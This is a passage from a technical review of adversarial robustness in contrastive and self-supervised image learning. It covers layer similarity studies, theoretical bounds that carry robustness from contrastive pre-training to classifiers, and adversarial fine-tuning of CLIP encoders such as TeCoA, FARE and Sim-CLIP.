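| Both | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Both, with selected pictures | 75.5% | 42.0% |

On a ResNet-18, adding the contrastive term alone raised robust accuracy from 48.81% to 50.31%, but adding it when the stability term was already present raised accuracy by only 0.27 points. These effects are uncertain because Bui and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 pictures for these networks, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.5 points. The small effects agree with the comparison of normally trained networks, where the form of the loss also mattered less than the labels.

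SupCon trained without attacks gives no protection at the usual budget. Bui and colleagues measured 1.2% accuracy under five steps of PGD, and 0% under 250 steps and under AutoAttack. *Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training* (2022) reports 18.3% for SupCon under ten steps, probably because the attack was weak. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) proposes that clustering features by class makes them inherently resistant to attacks, but its evidence comes from FGSM, a single-step attack.

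Bui and colleagues also explain robustness by how tightly the classes cluster. They divide the average distance within a class, including attacked images, by the distance between classes. They find that a lower ratio goes with higher robust accuracy, but the size of the drop doesn't match the size of the gain. An earlier method of theirs raised accuracy under PGD from 48.1% to 51.5% but barely changed the ratio, from 0.64 to 0.63. ASCL without selection lowered the ratio to 0.49 and gained only another 1.2 points.

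### Comparing the networks layer by layer

Two networks can be equally accurate and still represent images differently, so Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, compared the layers of networks trained in three ways: supervised learning with cross-entropy, supervised contrastive learning, and contrastive learning without labels. They trained a ResNet-50 each way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without adversarial attacks.

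Adversarial pre-training for the two contrastive schemes resembled ACL's Dual Stream, except that the adversarial loss compared a whole image with its attacked copy. The attack used five PGD steps with a budget of 8/255. The researchers then applied the three usual protocols, which range from linear evaluation to adversarial fine-tuning.

They compared layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the features that two layers produce for the same pictures, with one row per picture and the mean of each column removed. In its common linear form,

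$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer's features are a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if no feature in one layer correlates with any feature in the other. It can compare layers of different sizes, and the same layer's response to clean and attacked pictures.

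Without adversarial training, clean and attacked pictures had very different features under all three schemes, especially near the end of the network. Adversarial training made these features much more similar, and larger attack budgets during training increased the similarity further. In the network trained without labels, however, the similarity dipped in the middle layers. Adversarial fine-tuning with labels reduced this dip and made that network much more robust, but it changed little in the two networks that had used labels from the start.

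Ghofrani and colleagues then compared networks trained under different schemes with each other. Only the early layers were similar after ordinary training, but the later layers were also more alike after adversarial training. The researchers concluded that the adversarially trained networks were converging on a universal set of representations.

### A shared mechanism or a shared constraint

The similarity between clean and attacked features is unsurprising, since the training losses directly or indirectly reward it. The similarity between schemes is more informative, because no loss rewards resemblance between networks. However, Ghofrani and colleagues present it as heatmaps without numbers, so it is hard to tell how similar the networks are.

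Two layers can have a high CKA and still differ in an important way. Suppose they share one feature with a standard deviation of 10, and each has a second feature with a standard deviation of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other layer. Their CKA is $10{,}000/10{,}001$, or about 0.9999. A classifier could still rely on the second feature, and an attacker could exploit it.

The networks whose representations supposedly converged also differed greatly in robustness. With a frozen encoder and a linear layer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the network trained without labels had 11.91% accuracy under 40-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 32.52% for the supervised network. Both accuracies are low compared with other studies, possibly because the networks were trained for only 200 epochs. The representations of better-trained networks might be either more similar or less similar.

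Training networks to resist attacks could make their representations similar even if their losses work differently. The need for robustness rules out features that attacks within the budget can change a lot, and networks with fewer usable features will tend to learn more of the same ones. Jones and colleagues described robustness as this kind of constraint in 2022, after finding that robust networks with different architectures also resemble each other. A shared mechanism, such as the energy-based model of Wang and colleagues, could produce the same similarity, so CKA can't distinguish between the two explanations.

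Ghofrani and colleagues did not include networks that became robust in some other way, for example through random noise or attacks on a rotation task. Including them would make a better test. If these networks came to resemble the supervised network just as closely, the constraint would be enough to explain the convergence.

### Useful but fragile features

The constraint explanation assumes that ordinary networks use features which attacks can easily change. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that such features are real patterns in the data that help to predict the class, even though people can't see them. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change within the budget:

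$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \ge 0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets only the condition on the left. In one experiment behind the theory, researchers slightly change a picture of a dog until a network predicts "cat", then label it "cat". A new network trained only on such pictures can still classify ordinary cats correctly, although every training picture labelled "cat" looks like something else to a person. The changes to the pictures must therefore have added something that helps to identify cats.

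*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a network's decision boundary without adding or removing any useful feature.

The original experiments used only supervised learning. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether the same features help self-supervised learners. They built two versions of CIFAR-10 by altering pictures until a supervised network computed the same features for them as for a given original. They used an adversarially trained network to make a "robust" version and an ordinary network to make a "non-robust" version, which looks like noise to people.

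Li and colleagues then trained encoders on the robust and non-robust versions, fitted a linear layer and tested it on ordinary pictures. SimCLR kept 79.1% of its usual accuracy when trained on the robust version, but only 43.3% when trained on the non-robust one. They tried four kinds of training, including masked-image and diffusion models, and the worst kept 30.7% with the non-robust version. Ilyas and colleagues, who looked only at supervised learning, had found the two versions almost equally useful. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training. The non-robust features they extracted from the self-supervised networks did not carry over to other kinds of training either.

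Another possible explanation is that SimCLR's augmentation (cropping, blurring and colour changes) destroys faint patterns before the encoder can learn them. Training SupCon on the same pictures would test this, since SupCon combines labels with strong augmentation, but Li and colleagues did not include it. Non-robust features are still of some use to SimCLR, because 43.3% of its usual accuracy is well above chance, although the linear layer, which uses labels, may account for part of this.

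Stronger testing also contradicted the theory's suggestion that robust features are enough to make a network robust without adversarial training. Li and colleagues trained ordinary supervised networks on robust pictures, from which an adversarially trained supervised encoder had been used to remove fragile features. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 3.52%, and the least robust of the four kinds of training scored 0.23%.

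Li and colleagues found that attacks on one supervised network usually fooled supervised networks with other architectures, but worked much less well on a self-supervised network with the same architecture. Attacks should transfer poorly between the two kinds of training if each has its own fragile features. Having different fragile features would also explain why adversarial training, which removes them, makes networks more alike.

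The loss used for the attack also mattered. Li and colleagues found that raising the cross-entropy of a normally trained network had only a limited effect on its contrastive loss, and vice versa. The adversarially trained encoder of Ghofrani and colleagues shows a similar separation. An attack on its contrastive loss at 8/255 lowered classification accuracy only from 70.13% to 65.88%, while an attack on the cross-entropy lowered it to 11.91%. The encoder had learned to resist the attack used in its training, but most of that resistance did not carry over to the classifier.

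## Bounds that carry robustness from the contrastive loss to the classifier, 2023–2025

The energy-based derivation gives both kinds of adversarial training the same form, but it does not show that robustness learned without labels will carry over to a classifier. In 2023 two groups tried to prove that it does, with theorems that bound the classifier's loss under attack in terms of the contrastive loss from pre-training. Both theorems assume that a positive pair is two different images of the same class, whereas contrastive learning makes both views from a single image. The bounds are also too loose to predict a real network's accuracy.

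### The argument for clean pictures

Both groups started from a theory of ordinary contrastive learning by Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*. It assumes that pictures come from hidden classes, such as "dog", which the training algorithm never sees. A positive pair is two pictures drawn independently from one randomly chosen class. A negative is a picture from a second randomly chosen class, which may be the same as the first. The later classification task uses the same classes.

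Let $g(x)$ be the features of picture $x$. With one negative, the contrastive loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{con}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(g(x)^\top (g(x^+) - g(x^-))\big)\Big], \qquad \ell(v) = \log_2(1 + e^{-v}) .$$

This is InfoNCE with a single negative, apart from the base of the logarithm and the temperature. To test the encoder, Arora and colleagues use a mean classifier, which needs no further training. It averages the features of each class $c$ into a vector $\mu_c$ and assigns a picture to the class with the largest $g(x)^\top \mu_c$. Let $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ be its average loss on two-class questions such as "dog or cat?", and let $\eta$ be the chance that two random draws give the same class. Then

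$$L_{\mathrm{cls}}(g) \le \frac{L_{\mathrm{con}}(g) - \eta}{1 - \eta} .$$

The proof first replaces the features of the positive and the negative with the means of their classes. Because $\ell$ is convex, this replacement cannot raise the average loss (Jensen's inequality). With probability $\eta$, the positive and the negative share a class, so their means cancel and the loss is $\ell(0) = 1$. Otherwise, the loss equals that of the mean classifier.

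With ten equally common classes, $\eta = 0.1$. If the contrastive loss is 0.37, the classification loss is at most $0.27/0.9 = 0.3$. Each wrong answer has a loss of at least 1, so the mean classifier gets at most 30% of the two-class questions wrong. If the contrastive loss is 0.55 or more, the bound on the error rate is 50% or higher, so it doesn't rule out guessing.

Negatives from the same class make a low contrastive loss hard to reach. The loss is at least $\eta$ even for a perfect encoder, and much higher for one that spreads the images of a class widely. Arora and colleagues bound this excess by a measure of the spread within classes. They also give a counterexample in which contrastive learning picks an encoder far worse than the best one available, so there is no general guarantee that it will match supervised training.

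### How closely the two losses track each other

Contrastive learning normally uses hundreds of negatives, and the bound gets much looser as their number grows. The version of the bound for many negatives divides by the probability that none of them shares the picture's class. With ten classes and 512 negatives, this probability is $0.9^{512}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-24}$.

Bao, Nagano and Nozawa (2022), in *On the Surrogate Gap between Contrastive and Supervised Losses*, avoided this division and bounded the classification loss from below as well as from above. Their result covers all $C$ classes at once and InfoNCE with $K$ negatives. For equally common classes and a temperature $\tau$, it is

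$$\ln\frac{CK}{(K+1)^2} - 2\ln\cosh\frac1\tau \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{cls}} - L_{\mathrm{NCE}} \;\le\; \ln\frac{C}{K} + 2\ln\cosh\frac1\tau .$$

For a given contrastive loss, the classification loss must lie within a window of width $4\ln\cosh(1/\tau) + 2\ln(1+1/K)$. Increasing the number of negatives, $K$, narrows the window slightly, but the temperature $\tau$ matters far more. For $K = 512$, the width is 1.7 at $\tau = 1$, 5.3 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 37 at $\tau = 0.1$, the best temperature in the SimCLR runs on ImageNet. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, and the lowest loss a mean classifier can reach at $\tau = 1$ is 0.8. Even the narrowest of these windows is therefore wider than the gap between guessing and the best possible loss.

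In practice the two losses moved together much more closely than this. On a synthetic data set, Bao and colleagues plotted one loss against the other during training, and the curves had nearly the same slope as the bounds. On CIFAR-10, their upper bound was closer to the measured loss than the others they compared. But they used labels to draw the positives from the true CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy also fell as they added negatives, although the classification loss did not get much worse, so a good bound on the loss may still be a poor guide to accuracy.

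### The same argument under attack

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, extended the argument of Arora and colleagues to adversarial examples in February 2023. Their contrastive loss lets an attacker change the picture $x$ but not its positive or its negative:

$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{con}}(g) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g(x+\delta)^\top(g(x^+) - g(x^-))\big)\Big] .$$

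This matches the methods that attack one view, such as RoCL, better than those that attack both views or the negatives. Let $\tilde L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ be the mean classifier's average loss on two-class questions when an attacker may change $x$ to raise that loss. If $\hat g$ is the encoder with the lowest contrastive loss on $M$ training examples and $g$ is any encoder of the same type, then with high probability

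$$\tilde L_{\mathrm{cls}}(\hat g) \le \frac{\tilde L_{\mathrm{con}}(g) - \eta\,\ell(0)}{1-\eta} + \frac{S_M}{1-\eta},$$

where $S_M$ allows for having only $M$ examples. The first part is the clean bound with attacked losses in place of clean ones.

The proof works because an attacker who knows the particular positive and negative can do at least as much damage, on average, as one who knows only their classes. Suppose an attack on the mean classifier turns a dog picture into $x'$. An attacker of the contrastive loss can use the same $x'$, and may find a better one for each positive and negative. Jensen's inequality then applies to the attacked picture as it did to the clean one. When both classes are the same, the means cancel and the attack has no effect.

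If the attacked contrastive loss is 0.46 and there are ten classes, the mean classifier gets at most 40% of the two-class questions wrong under attack, ignoring $S_M$. This guarantees nothing about the usual ten-class test, where a picture can be mistaken for any of nine wrong classes and the error can therefore be up to nine times the two-class error. Guaranteeing 50% robust accuracy on that test would require a two-class error below 5.6%. Zou and Liu also give a bound for many negatives, but it has the same division that made the earlier clean bound so large.

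The theorem applies when an encoder is tested with the mean classifier or with the most robust linear layer that its features allow, which adversarial training of that layer is meant to find. It doesn't apply when the linear layer is trained on clean images, the most demanding of the usual protocols, because such a layer may be less robust than the mean classifier.

Zou and Liu also studied a loss that compares the attacked picture with the average features of a block of $b$ positives, all from one class, and with those of a block of $b$ negatives, all from another. This loss gives a tighter bound. In their tests on CIFAR-10, larger blocks, up to $b = 10$, improved the mean classifier's robust accuracy.

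As $b$ grows, the averages approach the class means and the inequality in the bound becomes an equality. In the limit, adversarial contrastive training is supervised adversarial training of the mean classifier, with a constant added to the loss for same-class pairs. Having labels therefore amounts to having unlimited positives from each class. With a single positive, the contrastive loss is a noisier, higher version of the supervised loss.

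### Network size and attack budget

The term $S_M$ depends on the network. For a fully connected network with $d$ layers and $W$ weights, let $P$ be the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, where a layer's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. If the attacker has a max-norm budget $\epsilon$, the pictures have $m$ values between 0 and 1, and neither the loss nor the activation function amplifies changes, the main part of $S_M$ is, up to a constant,

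$$4\,m\,P^2\,(1+\epsilon)\,\sqrt{\frac{dW}{M}} .$$

For a network with four layers and five million weights, trained on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the square root is 20 and $4m$ is 12,288. Even if every layer had a norm of only 1, the term would be about 250,000, whereas guessing gives a loss of 1. Bounds that depend on the number of weights are often this loose.

The attack budget has little effect in this formula, where a budget of 8/255 makes the term only 3% larger than it would be with no attack. Schmidt and colleagues suggested, based on their model, that robust learning may need many times more examples than ordinary learning, but this bound is too coarse to show such a difference. The budget affects the bound mainly through the contrastive loss, which rises as the budget grows.

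Zou and Liu took one practical suggestion from the formula, to penalise large layer norms during training. They tested it on a small network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, measuring the mean classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. With a small penalty, accuracy under PGD rose from 67.67% to 69.25% at a budget of 0.01 and from 46.71% to 48.17% at 0.02. Under FGSM at 0.02, accuracy was almost exactly 45.9% with no penalty and with the two weaker penalties, but 55.64% with the strongest. This isolated ten-point jump is hard to interpret, and weight penalties also help many networks trained without contrastive learning.

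### A bound with a separate term for the attack

In *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning* (2023, revised 2025), Tran, Tran and colleagues bound the classifier's loss under attack by the contrastive loss on clean images, multiplied by a factor for how far attacks can move the features. They call this the first theoretical treatment of the problem, but Zou and Liu's, which they do not cite, came earlier.

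Let $q$ be the distribution of the encoder's features on clean pictures and $q^a$ their distribution after an attack $a$. The theorem measures the difference between them with the chi-squared divergence,

$$D(q^a, q) = \int \frac{(q^a(z) - q(z))^2}{q(z)}\,dz .$$

If $x'$ is the attacked picture and $V$ is the weight matrix of the linear layer, the bound is

$$\min_V \mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(V g(x'), y)}\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{L_{\mathrm{NCE}}(g) + A}\;\Big(1 + \max_a \sqrt{D(q^a, q)}\Big),$$

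where $A$ depends on the number and weight of the negatives. The maximum covers every attack that stays within the budget.

The right-hand side can be explained by starting with the classifier's clean loss, which the contrastive loss bounds much as it does in the result of Bao and colleagues. Moving from clean to attacked features then changes the average loss by at most the square root of the clean loss times the square root of the divergence, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. This is why the left-hand side has an unusual square root inside the average.

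Suppose that the contrastive loss plus the constant is 0.64 and the largest divergence is 0.25. The density of attacked features then typically differs from that of clean ones by about half. The bound is

$$\sqrt{0.64} \times \big(1 + \sqrt{0.25}\big) = 0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2 .$$

This gives no guarantee about accuracy. When a classifier gets a picture wrong, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$, whose square root is about 0.83. The average root could therefore be 1.2 even if every answer were wrong. To guarantee 50% robust accuracy, the bound would have to be below 0.42. With the same divergence, the contrastive loss plus the constant would have to fall from 0.64 to below 0.08.

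The printed constant also seems to be wrong. For ordinary InfoNCE with $K$ negatives, $A$ approaches $-\ln K$ as $K$ grows. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a nearly perfect encoder. Half of the negatives then match the picture as well as the positive does, so the contrastive loss is about $\ln(K/2)$. Adding $A$ leaves about $-\ln 2$, which has no real square root. The corresponding term in Bao and colleagues' result is $\ln(C/K)$, where $C$ is the number of classes, so the printed constant is probably missing $\ln C$.

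### When the divergence is finite

The chi-squared divergence is infinite if an attack produces features where clean pictures never do. This is hard to avoid when taking the maximum over all attacks. An attack can turn every picture within the budget of one particular picture into that picture, which puts a share of the attacked features on a single point. If the clean features vary continuously, they have zero probability at that point, and the divergence is infinite.

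Digital pictures take only finitely many values, so the divergence can be finite in practice, but it can still be very large. If 1% of pictures can move to a point with a clean probability of $10^{-12}$, the divergence is about $10^8$ and the factor in the bound is about 10,000.

A second problem is that $q$ and $q^a$ describe features without their labels. If an attack could swap the features of all dogs with those of all cats, the overall distribution would not change and the divergence for this attack would be zero. But a classifier that was right about every clean picture would be wrong about every attacked one, and no other linear layer would do better than guessing if the attack adapted to it. An intermediate theorem of Tran and colleagues, which uses the divergence for only one attack, fails in this example as printed. The maximum in the final theorem offers some protection, because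 other attacks usually change the distribution. A safer version would compare features together with their labels, but measuring the divergence during pre-training would then require labels.

Tran and colleagues prove another bound that avoids the infinite divergence. It uses the adversarial InfoNCE loss and adds a second measure of the difference between distributions, the integral of $|q^a - q|$, which is at most 2. The bound multiplies this difference by $1/\tau + e^{1/\tau}$, which is 9.4 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 22,000 at 0.1. Even at 0.5, a difference of 0.02 would remove any guarantee of 50% accuracy.

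### A training method from the bound

Tran and colleagues wrote that their goal was to show that the terms in their theory improve robustness, not to set a record. Their method, GSA-RSL, makes the usual two views of each image and adds three things to the adversarial contrastive loss.

The first is the ordinary contrastive loss on clean views. It is included because it appears in the theorem's bound, although ACL's Dual Stream had already combined a clean and an adversarial loss in 2020. The printed training objective subtracts the clean loss, which would reward the encoder for failing to match clean views, whereas the text describes minimising it. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since the reported clean accuracy is high.

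Another addition is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low. Each update moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the clean loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. Tran and colleagues justify this method with a bound on the contrastive loss on new data. The bound also contains a term that grows with the number of weights. For a network with 11 million weights trained on 50,000 examples, that term is in the thousands unless the weights are very small compared with the distance moved.

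The last addition is a discriminator, a small network that learns to distinguish the features of clean and attacked views. The attack is designed to raise the contrastive loss and make the two sets of features easy to distinguish, while the encoder learns to make them hard to distinguish. The discriminator estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is easier to train on than the divergences in the theorems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, so a low value does little to limit the chi-squared divergence, which may be infinite.

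In the main experiment, Tran and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, froze it and fitted a linear layer on clean pictures. These are the results under 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 76.35% | 38.52% |
| Adversarial and clean contrastive losses | 84.44% | 40.91% |
| The same, with sharpness-aware minimisation | 84.74% | 41.04% |
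| The same, with the discriminator | 84.41% | 41.51% |
| GSA-RSL, with both | 85.08% | 41.69% |

GSA-RSL's robust accuracy was 3.2 points higher than RoCL's, but sharpness-aware minimisation and the discriminator together added only 0.8 of those points. Under AutoAttack, GSA-RSL reached 38.60% and RoCL 34.23%. On CIFAR-100, the lead in robust accuracy was only 0.7 points, although clean accuracy rose from 37.30% to 54.21%.

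Tran and colleagues also got small gains when they added the new parts to stronger methods. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 39.76% to 40.82% for AdvCL, from 34.40% to 35.58% for ACL and from 42.13% to 43.30% for DynACL. These consistent gains suggest that the additions are useful, but they are weak support for the theorem. Many regularisers raise accuracy by about one point, and an inaccurate bound can still lead to a good regulariser.

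The bound also suggests that a lower clean contrastive loss should help robustness, whereas giving more weight to clean accuracy in supervised adversarial training often reduces robustness. In the experiments of Tran and colleagues, a higher weight on the clean contrastive loss improved both clean and robust accuracy. This agrees with the view that contrastive methods struggle to learn good features and robustness at the same time. However, DynACL gained robustness by shifting weight away from the clean loss late in training, so the best weight probably depends on how far the features have developed.

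### Two dogs or two crops of one dog

All of these proofs assume that the image and its positive are drawn independently from the same class. In the experiments on real contrastive training, including those of Tran and colleagues, the positive is another augmentation of the same image. This difference matters because an encoder can match two crops of one dog image without learning anything that applies to other dogs.

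Imagine an encoder that recognises each picture individually and gives it a random direction in feature space. Two views of one picture have a similarity of 1, and views of different pictures have a similarity of about 0. With 254 negatives and a temperature of 0.1, the contrastive loss is

$$\ln\big(1 + 254\,e^{-10}\big) \approx 0.01,$$

which is almost perfect. The encoder may also resist every attack within the budget. But it carries no information about classes, so the mean classifier can only guess on new pictures. If the positive had to be a different picture of the same class, the loss would be $\ln 255 \approx 5.5$. The proofs rule out this encoder because their contrastive loss would be high, while the loss that real training measures would be low.

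*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) defends the assumption by making the hidden classes narrower, for example one specific type of car instead of all cars, so that two views of the same car are closer to two independent draws from its class. In the limit, where every picture is its own class, the assumption holds exactly because the two augmentations are independent. The theorem then guarantees that the encoder can tell one training picture from another, which the encoder with random directions does perfectly. A guarantee about broader classes, such as dogs and cats, requires something that connects the narrow classes.

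When Bao and colleagues dropped the independence assumption, their bounds still held if each side was loosened by up to $2/\tau$, which is 4 at a temperature of 0.5. This is more than the loss from guessing at random among ten classes, so the loosened bounds are valid but don't rule out a classifier that has learned nothing.

Strong augmentation may supply part of the missing connection by making crops of different dogs look alike, but the DynACL experiments showed that it also harms adversarial training. Augmentation doesn't appear in any of the bounds, so they cannot explain this conflict, which is the largest known cause of the gap between contrastive and supervised adversarial training.

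### Whether the bounds predict robust accuracy

In their main experiments, both Zou and Liu and Tran and colleagues test training methods suggested by the bounds. They do not compare a bound's value with a trained network's measured loss. This comparison would be difficult because the theorems need the true maximum over all attacks, and PGD can fall well short of it, as RoCL's results under AutoAttack showed.

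The encoder that Ghofrani and colleagues trained kept most of its accuracy under an attack on its contrastive loss but lost most of it under an attack on the cross-entropy. This shows that resistance to the attack used in real contrastive training is not enough to make a classifier robust. The result does not contradict Zou and Liu's theorem, because the encoder learned from views of single pictures and nobody showed that its loss with same-class positives was low.

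Zou and Liu's bound is the more secure of the two results. Its central step is short, it needs no divergence between distributions, and it becomes exact as the number of same-class positives grows. It gives good reason to expect robustness to carry over to the classifier when the positives represent whole classes. This may also explain why the pseudo-labels in AdvCL and DynACL++ help, since images in one cluster are closer to independent draws from a class than two crops of the same image are.

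### Comparing results from different papers

The experiments of Tran and colleagues also show why one should not combine robust accuracies from different papers in a single ranking. They measured 34.23% for RoCL under AutoAttack, while Luo and colleagues had reported 26.12%. Both groups used CIFAR-10, a frozen ResNet-18, a linear layer trained on clean images and perturbations of up to 8/255. This eight-point difference is almost twice the gain over RoCL that Tran and colleagues report for their own method.

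The order of the methods changes too. These are the results of the two groups for three encoders under this protocol:

| Method | Luo and colleagues | Tran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 26.12% | 34.23% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 34.40% |
| DynACL | 45.04% | 42.13% |

ACL leads RoCL by 11.5 points in one column and by 0.2 in the other. Comparing GSA-RSL's 38.60% from one paper with the ACL and RoCL results from the other would make GSA-RSL appear to beat ACL by one point and RoCL by more than twelve. In the experiments of Tran and colleagues, it beat them by 4.2 and 4.4 points.

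Different training lengths, weight decay, augmentation or code versions could all cause such shifts, and the published results do not show which did. DynACL ranks above the two older methods in both columns, so that ranking is more trustworthy than any single difference in the results. For smaller gains, good evidence requires a comparison in which one group trained and attacked all the networks in the same way.

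## Adversarial fine-tuning of large pretrained encoders, 2023–2026

Most of the networks in the earlier sections were small and trained on small image datasets. Since 2023, researchers have used adversarial training to make large pretrained encoders more robust, especially CLIP, which learned from images and their captions. They briefly fine-tune the encoder on adversarial images, using class names, captions or the features it produced before fine-tuning as the target. Class names give the most robustness on the dataset that supplied the labels. Targets without class labels often transfer better to other tasks, but this depends on the amount of training and the attack used for testing.

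### Why fine-tune CLIP

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP in 2021 on 400 million pictures with captions. An image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$ map pictures and text into one feature space. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between picture $x_i$ and caption $t_j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, CLIP minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

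The first term trains the model to pick the right caption for each picture, and the second trains it to pick the right picture for each caption. Together the two terms are InfoNCE in both directions, with a caption in place of the second view.

CLIP can classify pictures without training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the phrase whose features are most similar to the picture's. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial attacks with a budget of 2/255 reduced CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to 0.0%.

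Fine-tuning CLIP takes much less compute than training a robust version from scratch, which is one reason to do it. CLIP's original training made 32 passes over 400 million images, or 12.8 billion image views, and adding ten PGD steps to each update would take about eleven times as much compute. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with ten PGD steps per update for two passes over ImageNet's 1.2 million images, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training.

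The other reason is compatibility with systems that already use CLIP. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe pictures and answer questions about them, feed CLIP's features into a language model. If a robust encoder gives nearly the same features as CLIP on clean pictures, it can replace CLIP in these systems without retraining of the other parts.

### Four targets for an attacked picture

Mao and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It turns the ImageNet class names into phrases $t_k$, keeps their text features fixed, and runs supervised adversarial training on the image encoder:

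$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_y))\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t_k))\big)} .$$

The survey *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) describes this loss as a contrastive loss between images and text, while Schlarmann and colleagues call it a cross-entropy. Both descriptions are correct because the names of the other classes serve as the negatives.

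Schlarmann and colleagues found two problems with TeCoA. It protects only the similarities to the ImageNet class names, so fine-tuning can distort features that other classes depend on. Its loss also does not depend on the length of the feature vector, since doubling $\phi(z)$ leaves every cosine unchanged. LLaVA uses the vector without normalizing it, so the same doubling would change its input greatly.

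Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\mathrm{org}}$, and minimises

$$\ell_{\mathrm{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

In FARE, the attack perturbs an image to move its features as far as possible from those the original CLIP gives the clean image, and training reduces that distance. DeACL had also used a clean encoder's features as its target, but with a separate stability term. FARE needs only one term because the clean image is within the perturbation budget, so keeping the maximum distance small also keeps the clean image's features close to the original ones.

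A short theorem connects this loss to zero-shot classification. For any phrase $t$,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x),\psi(t))\big| \le \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\|_2}{\max\big(\|\phi(x)\|_2,\,\|\phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\|_2\big)} .$$

Suppose the original features have length 10 and fine-tuning moves them by 0.5. Then each cosine changes by at most 0.1, so if the cosine for "dog" was more than 0.2 higher than for every other class, the model still predicts "dog".

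Schlarmann and colleagues state the theorem for clean images, but the inequality holds for any two vectors, including the features of an attacked image. A small FARE loss therefore guarantees robust predictions wherever the original CLIP's top class led by a large enough margin. This links a label-free loss to a classifier more directly than the 2023 bounds do, because it does not rely on hidden classes or same-class positives. Like those bounds, it holds only if the loss is computed with the true maximum over all attacks.

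Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity. If $R_c$ and $R_p$ are the features that the current encoder gives to the clean and the attacked picture, and $\mathrm{sg}$ marks a vector that training treats as a constant, their loss is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\cos(R_p,\, \mathrm{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c,\, \mathrm{sg}(R_p))\big].$$

Hossain and Imteaj argue that squared distance captures meaning poorly in high dimensions, but for vectors of length one it equals two minus twice the cosine, so the two measures differ only in how they treat length. The more important change is that both vectors come from the encoder being trained. FARE's loss ties the features to the original CLIP, while in Sim-CLIP only the starting weights do. An encoder that gave every picture the same features would have a perfect Sim-CLIP loss but a poor FARE loss. Hossain and Imteaj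 rely on stopped gradients to prevent this collapse.

It is also unclear whether Sim-CLIP is fully label-free. Hossain and Imteaj write that they discard the ImageNet labels, but this contradicts their formula for the attack, which maximises a cross-entropy at the true label.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvFLYP, which returns to CLIP's own loss, $\ell_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$. The method uses one million captioned images from the web and perturbs all the images in a batch jointly to raise this loss. It then trains the image encoder to match the perturbed images to their captions, while the text encoder stays frozen.

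| Method | Target for the attacked picture | Negatives | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | text of its class | text of the other classes | class labels |
| FARE | original CLIP's features of the clean picture | none | none |
| Sim-CLIP | current features of the clean picture | none | none in the loss |
| AdvFLYP | its caption | other captions and pictures in the batch | captions |

AdvFLYP falls between supervised and self-supervised training. Nobody labelled its pictures for the purpose, but people wrote the captions.

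### Class labels against the original features

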